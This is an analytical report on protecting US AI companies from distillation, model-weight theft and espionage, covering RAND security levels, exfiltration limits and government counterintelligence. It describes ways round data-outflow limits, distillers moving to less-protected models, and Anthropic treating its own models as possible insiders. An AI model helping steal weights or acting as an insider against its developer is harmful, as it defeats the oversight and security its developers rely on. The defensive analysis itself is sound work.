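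Anthropic's reports describe its clues but don't reproduce the account records, so outsiders can't check how it tied each campaign to a company. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports restrictions on chip sales to China and cites distillation as a reason for them. The advisory makes the overall account more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them. It is much clearer that the exchanges took place than how much they improved the Chinese models.

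### Is distillation theft?

In written testimony to the House China committee in April 2026, Mahmood listed distillation among the methods Chinese companies use to "steal and subvert American AI", though the legal status of distillation is less clear.

The simplest complaint is breach of contract, because the leading AI companies' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's also exclude users in China. But breach of contract is not normally theft, and a company that signed up through a reseller under a false name is hard to sue.

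Trade-secret law is hard to apply to Claude's answers. Any paying customer can get them, so they are hardly secret, and the law expressly allows people to work out how a product was made by studying it. Anthropic has a better argument over the detailed reasoning it hides from customers, which several of these companies allegedly extracted. The law treats misrepresentation, such as using a fake identity, as an improper means of getting a secret. Copyright is unlikely to help much, because American law protects only works with a human author.

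Using stolen credit cards or someone else's login is a crime, whatever the person does with the answers. Anthropic says the resellers did both. So the case for calling this theft is strongest when it is about how the distillers gained access, and weakest against someone who paid for an account and trained a model on the answers.

Critics also object that the AI companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors to settle a lawsuit. The judge in that case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that collecting pirated copies in a permanent library was not. This distinction helps Anthropic a little, because its own complaint is also about how someone obtained material. But the ruling makes it harder for the company to argue that learning from another's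 work is wrong in itself.

### Why threat-intelligence staff look for it

A distillation campaign can succeed without any employee of the targeted company doing anything wrong, so staff who watch for insiders would see nothing unusual in badge records, downloads or work laptops. The campaign leaves traces in customer accounts, payments and requests to the model. That is why Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates these campaigns, and why the brief of OpenAI's equivalent team includes misuse by customers.

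These investigators can seldom tell much from one request. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst could come from any business, but tens of thousands of variations on it, from hundreds of accounts that pay with the same cards, are more suspicious. Anthropic tries to link accounts to an organisation before it acts, because a reseller can replace a single banned account almost at once. Even then, when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group of accounts.

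Anthropic also now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. It says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of its Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

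Mistakes in identifying distillers harm customers instead of employees. The September advisory suggests that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an honest customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

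## Could a government steal a model by hacking?

A government with a strong hacking agency could probably steal the weights of a leading AI model if it made the theft a priority. Anthropic concedes that its defences can't reliably stop such an attack, and people familiar with the latest security ratings say OpenAI is in much the same position. Stealing Claude's weights would give a thief more than distilling Claude from its answers, because the weights contain the whole model. Anthropic also couldn't cut off the thief by banning an account. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has stolen weights from either company.

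### RAND's five levels

Security specialists usually measure these defences on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines each security level (SL) as the protection a company needs against one group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
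|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

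Level 4 attackers have ten times the budget of level 3 attackers, and level 5 attackers have a hundred times the budget of level 4 attackers. Even a level 5 system does not guarantee protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, quotes the definition of such a system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

RAND puts insiders in the same group as crime syndicates, presumably because a disgruntled employee with access can get as far as a skilled gang starting from outside. Insiders matter at the higher levels too, because a state agency can do everything a gang can and can also bribe or blackmail an employee or get its own candidate hired. RAND includes all three among 38 methods of stealing weights. A company therefore needs more than good network security to reach even level 3.

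The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a serious danger. They disagreed much more about how well bribery, physical break-ins and other methods outside ordinary hacking would work, and about what the strongest states can do. Evidence is scarce. Many national security experts told RAND that the public had never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about, so the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

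RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and one from Mistral, a French company, leaked in 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the company. Meta had given its model to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. Faisal writes that the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminals, but it can't rely on keeping out skilled government hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating describes each company's defences as a whole rather than those around a particular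 model. The rating doesn't cover Nvidia, whose main secrets are chip designs.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, was harsher. She told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what they need against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match the dangers they describe. She said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The experts RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 report included Neuberger and Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief.

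Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because an outsider can't see how the company has set up its computers, and Anthropic keeps details of its defences secret. But an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as strengths, so the rating could also be too generous. Anthropic could help settle the question by giving RAND or another assessor access, as it did when METR studied the pace of its research.

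Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, so OpenAI's view of its rating is less clear than Anthropic's. The rating fits with *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which had earlier put the leading companies broadly at level 3.

### What attackers have managed so far

Some recent break-ins took far fewer resources than a state has. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so OpenAI could learn from the attack without being harmed by it.

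A few of Anthropic's contractors at data-labelling firms found another way in by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to the company's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. They could use the models but didn't reach any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic acted only because of the tip.

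States have hacked targets that should be better defended than an AI company. American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets them target many organisations. RAND's examples of earlier victims include American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme.

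AI also lets attackers move faster and against more targets with fewer resources, Anthropic wrote in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. RAND's experts judged each method of attack by what was feasible when they were asked, and the researchers warned that this could change. A criminal gang may now be able to carry out an attack that only a state could in 2024. If so, a company that had not changed its defences would have dropped a security level.

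### What Anthropic puts out of scope

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, has an appendix on the security of model weights. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) in a new way. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can stop these attackers.

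Anthropic's inability to stop such states puts it below level 4. Leaving out sophisticated insiders also casts doubt on level 3, which is supposed to cover insiders. Anthropic's scaling policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to take the weights. The risk report therefore gives some support to Rosen's harsher view, although RAND may have had insiders with less access in mind.

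Anthropic's statement that no other developer does better is harder to check, because Anthropic has no access to the internal systems of OpenAI or Google. Anthropic makes the same objection about access to RAND's ratings.

The appendix lists ten controls. For example, two people have to approve any access to weights, so a foreign service that recruits one employee still has to recruit or deceive a second. Computers run only programs on an approved list, and staff with powerful cloud accounts have to prove who they are every hour. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify the six. The redactions keep useful information from attackers, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial.

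Anthropic expects theft of its models to become harder to prevent. It is adding computers at several cloud providers, some with better security than others, and AI is improving attacks faster than defenders are improving their protection. Anthropic's success against distillation could also make stealing the weights more attractive, because checking customers' identities and hiding more of Claude's reasoning make it harder to copy Claude through an ordinary account.

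The use of other companies' data centres has caused a separate dispute. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that Anthropic had committed itself to stopping attacks by the staff of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and probably couldn't. An earlier version of Anthropic's security standard made exceptions for state programmes that specifically target the company and for about ten unusually capable private groups, and the post argues that cloud staff fall under neither. An Anthropic employee replied that their impression was that the company is well protected against partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authority to access the weights, though they admitted they didn't know all the details.

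### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defenders, because a leading model can take up terabytes and a hacker has to get all of that out of the data centre. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems where Anthropic keeps weights. The limit was one of more than 100 controls that the company introduced in 2025, mainly against attackers who don't work for a state.

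The time a transfer takes is its size divided by its speed. A byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, sending it takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| A collection of source code | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
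| A research memo | 1 megabyte | 0.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |

Nine days gives the security staff time to notice an unusual flow of data and cut it off. A thief can make the transfer less noticeable by slowing it down, but at 1 megabit per second it would take about three months, and by then the company might have a better model. A thief can also save time by taking a compressed copy that works slightly less well, so the company can't assume it has the full nine days.

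A company can strictly limit outgoing data because text is tiny compared with weights. If a typical answer has 1,000 words and takes up 6 kilobytes, a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry about 200 answers a second. But a popular service that sends 10,000 answers a second needs 480 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could extract a terabyte in less than five hours. The company therefore has to set separate limits for small groups of machines and check that the outgoing data looks like answers. RAND also points out that a model is hard to isolate because customers expect constant online access.

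These limits also depend on someone watching. Google took more than 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, and in that time a thief could have moved the terabyte many times over. Nor do the limits protect copies stored elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although companies are likely to confine weights to data centres in future. An attacker who takes control of the network may also be able to change a limit set there. RAND's level 4 calls for limits built into the hardware, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes Anthropic's network limits as progress towards that.

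A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of weights by nine days delays the theft of a research memo by less than a second. The company can't set the limit low enough to block the memo from leaving without also blocking its answers to customers. A thief may not even need the memo. RAND noted in 2024 that a model's architecture (how its parts fit together) can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know the architecture than need to copy the weights.

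According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), the methods that improve AI systems are far harder to contain than model weights, which a company can keep in one place, because they are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people. Someone can pass on a few of these methods in a short conversation or learn them from a glance at a screen. The researchers found 44 ways of stealing such knowledge and proposed five security levels for it, parallel to those for weights.

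A company can therefore protect weights largely with engineering, as long as it also stops insiders from getting round the controls. Protecting ideas depends much more on the people who know them, and on noticing when a foreign intelligence service takes an interest in one of those people. This is a stronger argument for hiring counterintelligence staff than the need to protect weights. A company could reach a high level on RAND's scale for securing weights and still lose its best methods if an employee revealed them in conversation.

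### What the companies are doing

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection against states would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can access. Mehta adds that these measures could slow the development of models. Researchers would find it harder to use outside software or work from home, and if only one company adopted the measures, it could fall behind its rivals.

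Anthropic has started to measure how much productivity it would lose under extreme security. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company wrote that it had built prototypes of its main research systems under such security, including work on computers cut off from outside networks, and had run real kinds of work on them. It didn't concentrate on matching physical security. In May the company had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because running a finished model in isolation is easier than moving a whole research department there.

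Anthropic's broadest security goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. But Anthropic thinks AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It says it expects to have met most of its goals by then, but this one is not due until July. If it is right about the timing of AI progress, the models most worth stealing could arrive several months before the defences are ready.

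Anthropic wants to be keeping central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and using AI to search them for signs of attack or of wrongdoing by insiders. It counts its own AI models as possible insiders. The records could help investigators reconstruct a theft, but they would also be valuable to a spy who obtained them.

Anthropic blacked out parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. It gives the full version to all its full-time employees. Staff need to know what they are supposed to build, but a foreign service could get the missing details from any full-time employee it had recruited.

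Anthropic recommends stronger defences for the whole industry than it has itself today. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations name RAND's level 4 and include protection against insiders, including the chief executive. That rule would be hard to enforce, since the chief executive can usually overrule or dismiss the people who guard the weights.

OpenAI has published less about how it protects weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company blocked outside connections unless staff had approved them, which makes it harder to send out anything large unnoticed. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra security during development for any model that reaches, or is expected to reach, the "critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes this but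 criticises the lack of detail on what the measures would be and when they would start. The promise also doesn't cover a model just short of the critical level, which a foreign intelligence service might want just as much.

Companies that want to reach level 5 still have no finished instructions for doing so. A first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026 and proposes data-centre rules meant to let researchers work productively. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, calls for a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that he doesn't expect the companies to manage it alone.

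On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and would give the company time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained leading model for research, EconoTimes reports.

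The delay helps security because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. It also frees some engineers to work on defences. But the weights of Anthropic's current models can still be stolen, smaller research projects are continuing, and six weeks is short compared with the months of work on the company's own list. If pretraining starts in January and takes less than half a year, Anthropic will have to guard the new weights before its July deadline.

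## What does the US government do to protect the companies?

The US government can investigate and prosecute people who spy on AI companies, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to help the companies protect themselves. Most of this help is optional for both sides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia can turn it down, and the agencies don't have to tell them when a foreign intelligence service is interested in one of their employees.

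### Which agencies help which companies

The FBI leads counterintelligence work inside the United States. Any company can call it, even one without a government contract, and its agents can warn people whom a foreign service seems to be targeting. The Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, usually through the local US Attorney's office, but its national security division has to approve a charge of economic espionage. In the OpenAI recorder case, the company's staff found the device, the FBI arrested Alfozan, and the US Attorney's office in San Francisco is prosecuting him.

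The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more for the companies it covers, but it covers only the roughly 10,000 cleared contractors, which are companies that the government allows to handle classified information. Each has to run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious contacts. DCSA's agents follow up the reports and brief the company on who is trying to get its secrets. A company without classified work doesn't have these duties or get this help. If an AI company has one classified contract, DCSA will take an interest in the people and sites cleared for that contract, but most of the company's researchers may never meet one of its agents.

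| Agency | What it does | Does it reach a company without classified work? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates spying and warns targets | Yes |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes | Yes |
| DCSA | Oversees and briefs cleared contractors | No |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Shares information about hackers and gives technical advice | Yes, if the company agrees to a partnership |
| Military investigators | Protect technology that the armed forces need | Sometimes |
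| Commerce Department | Enforces export controls | Yes, mainly as a regulator |

### What DCSA's figures measure

DCSA's yearly figures for foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology, as given by IANS, show incidents rising as a share of reports.

| | Reports of suspicious contacts | Incidents DCSA identified | Incidents as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous report | about 32,000 | more than 2,700 | 8% |
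| Fiscal 2025 | more than 22,000 | about 2,900 | 13% |

The share rose mainly because contractors sent in fewer reports, so the rise is weak evidence that spying has become much more common. If DCSA had again identified 2,700 incidents, the share would still have risen to 12 per cent. Contractors may have become better at leaving out harmless contacts, or fewer of them may have bothered to report. The share is also only a rough guide to how often a report is right, since several reports can concern the same incident.

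The figures are even less informative about AI companies. They cover cleared defence contractors and universities, so a request for missile parts counts as much as a request for AI research. A contractor's duty to report mainly concerns classified information and employees with clearances, and most AI researchers neither handle classified information nor hold clearances. The figures would also leave out a Chinese company that copies Claude through thousands of fake customer accounts. For AI companies, the public has only scattered estimates, such as the Google security team's estimate about honey traps.

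### The June memorandum

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that made it government policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Three days later, his *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) assigned that job to specific agencies.

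NSPM-11 is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. One paragraph deals with protecting the companies that make it. It orders the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include:

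- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a company's AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and computer security at data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The last item could resemble the free services that the NSA already offers defence contractors. For example, the NSA can stop their computers from connecting to web addresses that hackers use, and scan their networks for weaknesses visible from outside. Under the memorandum, an AI company without a defence contract could get similar help.

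The memorandum doesn't specify what help with vetting would involve. An agency might, for example, teach a company's staff to spot a false employment history, or check applicants' names against intelligence files that companies can't see. But those files contain mistakes and people with similar names, and an applicant can't correct a secret file. The Privacy Act also limits what agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents without their consent, so a company would probably have to ask applicants for permission first.

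The FBI's director and the Attorney General both received the memorandum, but its paragraph on partnerships assigns neither of them a task. This is odd, because a suspicious lunch invitation to an engineer is a matter for the FBI, while the NSA is much better at explaining how Chinese hackers break into a network. Under the memorandum, agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so four agencies could advise a company about its servers without any agency advising it about its staff.

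The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. The memorandum doesn't specify how many companies should join or what each should receive, so an agency could meet the deadline by doing very little. Under its terms, the work also depends on available funding, and nobody can enforce the memorandum in court. The agencies can share information like the September advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies as distillers, though that advisory was public.

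Another part of NSPM-11 could strain relations with the same companies. It requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. An AI company could therefore lose its government contracts while the government still wanted to keep the company's models away from China. The memorandum addresses this by letting agency heads make exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for sharing intelligence about threats.

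### The Super Intelligence Force and the Super Intelligence Task Force

In the autumn of 2026, the government created two bodies with nearly the same name. One is in the White House and makes policy, and the other is in the Justice Department and coordinates court cases.

Both names come from an order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. In government documents the term therefore covers a spam filter as well as Claude. AI researchers, by contrast, normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, and neither body deals only with such systems.

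Trump announced the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and its members include the vice-president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump said it was meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). That purpose is broad enough to include protecting companies from spies.

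Clayton linked the Force to espionage on 13 October, when he said in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement of Alfozan's arrest that the case showed why Trump's leadership in creating the Force was "so important". But OpenAI staff had found the recorder four days before Trump announced the Force, and the FBI arrested Alfozan five days after Trump's announcement. The Force therefore had little time to contribute, and the arrest is better evidence of what the FBI and a company's own staff can do without it.

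The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead it. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to the White House Force, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It will also absorb a unit that challenges state AI laws in federal court. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the department didn't say how many people would work for the task force or what it would cost.

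The task force is more concerned with crimes people commit using AI than with the theft of AI. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which closely follows the department's press release, lists the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other unlawful conduct. The release also says the task force will "safeguard" critical technology, which could include taking on trade-secret cases, but its first published guidance, issued on 3 December, covers how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Weiss recommended that companies limit what their AI agents are authorised to do, monitor the agents' effects and welcome independent testing.

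AI companies may thus be defendants as well as victims. A company that asks the FBI to investigate a spy may have to hand over internal messages and access logs, and its lawyers will worry about what else prosecutors might find in them. That gives companies another reason to deal with a suspected spy quietly. The worry is probably greatest at Nvidia, which the department has already subpoenaed as a witness.

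### The end of the strike force

While the administration was setting up these bodies, it had reportedly closed an older one that worked more directly on technology theft, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Justice and Commerce departments launched the strike force in early 2023, under President Biden. It was to operate in more than ten cities and enforce the laws that keep advanced American technology from hostile states, according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*.

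Its work covered both the theft of secrets and smuggling. Two of its first five cases, announced in May 2023, were against engineers accused of stealing source code to sell to Chinese competitors. The other three involved networks buying equipment and materials for Russia and Iran. It later coordinated the case against Ding, the Google engineer. By the end of 2024 it had brought 25 criminal cases. The New York Times called that a 50 per cent increase, according to IANS, which doesn't give the starting figure.

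The Times, citing six people, reported on 2 December 2026 that the Trump administration had since disbanded the strike force. That is fairly strong sourcing, but IANS gives neither a date nor a reason for the disbanding. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. In the reply as IANS quotes it, the official neither confirmed nor denied that the strike force had been disbanded.

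The official can cite examples such as Ding's conviction for trade-secret theft and the later sanctions on Chinese entities connected with him. In March 2026 prosecutors also charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those charges are still unproven and concern smuggling rather than spying on an AI company, but they show that prosecutors can still bring technology cases without the strike force.

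Losing the strike force may matter more for cases that are hard to put together. A case like Ding's needs an FBI agent, a prosecutor and someone who understands the technology, and a smuggling case also needs Commerce's export investigators. The strike force gave them a standing arrangement for working together in each city. Without it, someone has to arrange that cooperation for each case. The Justice Department's new task force isn't an obvious replacement, since the announcement mentions no role for Commerce. The number of comparable cases brought in 2025 and 2026 would be a better test than the Times's sources or the White House's list of actions, but the official's reply doesn't include that number.

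### What former officials asked Congress for

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Former officials often think their old agencies need more money and authority, but the companies' hiring supports their testimony, since a company that felt well protected by the FBI would have less reason to hire its own investigators.

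Feith, now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the committee detailed proposals. He argued that a company can go from obscurity to strategic importance in months, for instance when a prototype suddenly works, and that Chinese intelligence is looking for such companies. A company crosses what he calls the "counterintelligence threshold" when it becomes worth a foreign intelligence service's effort. The US government has no systematic way of noticing when this happens. Too often, Feith said, officials find out only because the company wins a defence contract, suffers a break-in or discovers a disloyal employee.

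He therefore wants the intelligence agencies, the FBI and several departments to look for companies crossing the threshold and offer them help. A company would get a named counterintelligence contact, better information about threats, a voluntary security assessment, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. It would have to accept stricter obligations only if it later received classified information or sensitive contracts.

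This part of the plan would mainly help start-ups, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia crossed any sensible threshold long ago and officials don't need a new system to notice them. The plan also carries a risk, because a list of companies the government considers newly important would be very useful to the foreign intelligence services the plan is meant to hinder.

Feith proposes a "security compact" with the leading AI companies. The government would give them classified intelligence about threats, help with investigations and vetting, and a quick joint response to break-ins. In exchange, the companies would meet serious standards for access to sensitive systems, monitoring, suppliers and handling incidents. This goes further than NSPM-11, which sets no specific requirements for companies that accept help. The exchange makes sense for the government because a secret warning is of little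 use to a company that can't act on it, and sharing one with a company that leaks may be dangerous. But Feith doesn't say who would set the standards, or what would happen to a company that took the intelligence and didn't meet them.

### Why agencies hold back warnings

Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*). They usually complain that a company hands over logs, names and suspicious messages and hears almost nothing back.

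One reason agencies may not warn a company is that a warning can reveal how they learned of the threat. Suppose the NSA has intercepted a call in which a foreign officer discusses an engineer. If the company suddenly cuts off the engineer's access, the officer will wonder what gave him away and may change phones. If he does, the agency loses a source that might have exposed other operations.

The FBI may also want to watch a suspect for longer than the company would like. Agents need evidence that will stand up in court, and they may hope to follow the employee to the person directing him, while the company mostly wants the losses to stop. In the Twitter case, the reported warning from Western intelligence officials protected users' data but probably kept the government from putting Alzabarah on trial, because he left the country after Twitter confronted him.

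Sometimes the agency can't be sure that the person it would warn is innocent. This is especially awkward with a chief executive, who has the authority to demand the details and may repeat them to the suspected friend. Huang wrote that officials never gave him a defensive briefing about Alice Huang. They may have begun to suspect her too late, wanted to keep watching her, or doubted that he would keep the warning to himself. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

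Officials can share classified details only with people who have a clearance and a need to know them, and many AI companies have few such people. An agency can remove the sensitive details, but what remains may be little more than a warning that foreign services are interested in AI researchers, which security chiefs already know. Officials also have to be careful about sharing suspicions that could end an innocent person's career, or information that would give one company an advantage over its competitors.

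Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people about threats of murder, serious injury and kidnapping, but not about the theft of research. An official must therefore use his own judgement about whether to warn a company of a suspected spy. He may decide that silence is safer, because a warning that exposes an operation will be traced back to him, while a theft he failed to prevent probably won't be.

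### How former officers can help

Former intelligence officers can't remove these obstacles, but they can help a company get more help from the government because they know what makes a report worth an agent's time. A report that says only "One of our engineers met a strange woman" will probably sit in a queue. One that includes her phone number, the date of each meeting, the exact questions she asked and two similar approaches to colleagues gives an agent something to check against existing files. If the details match a known case, the agent also has a reason to call back.

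Former agents are also better at understanding guarded advice. If an FBI agent who can't discuss a case suggests that a company "might want to review" who attended a certain conference, a lawyer may take this as a general tip, while a former agent will probably start checking the attendees that afternoon. Officials may also speak more freely to former agents because they trust them not to confront a suspect or email the warning widely.

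The law limits what a company gains by hiring former intelligence officers. They must still protect the secrets they learned in government, so they can't tell an employer what is in the CIA's files. Their clearances don't let them read classified material in a private job unless an agency approves access for that work. Federal law also bars a former FBI agent from trying to influence the bureau on a company's behalf over a particular case he worked on there. An old colleague who gives him classified details as a favour is committing a crime, even if the cause is good.

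Distributing warnings through personal contacts is also unfair. Companies that can afford to hire former officers will hear more than a start-up with 30 employees, even if the start-up's secrets are more valuable. The agencies also lose some of the people who know most about how foreign services target technology companies. Feith's proposal for named contacts would reduce the unfairness, because a founder who suspects an investor would know whom to call without having to hire a former officer.
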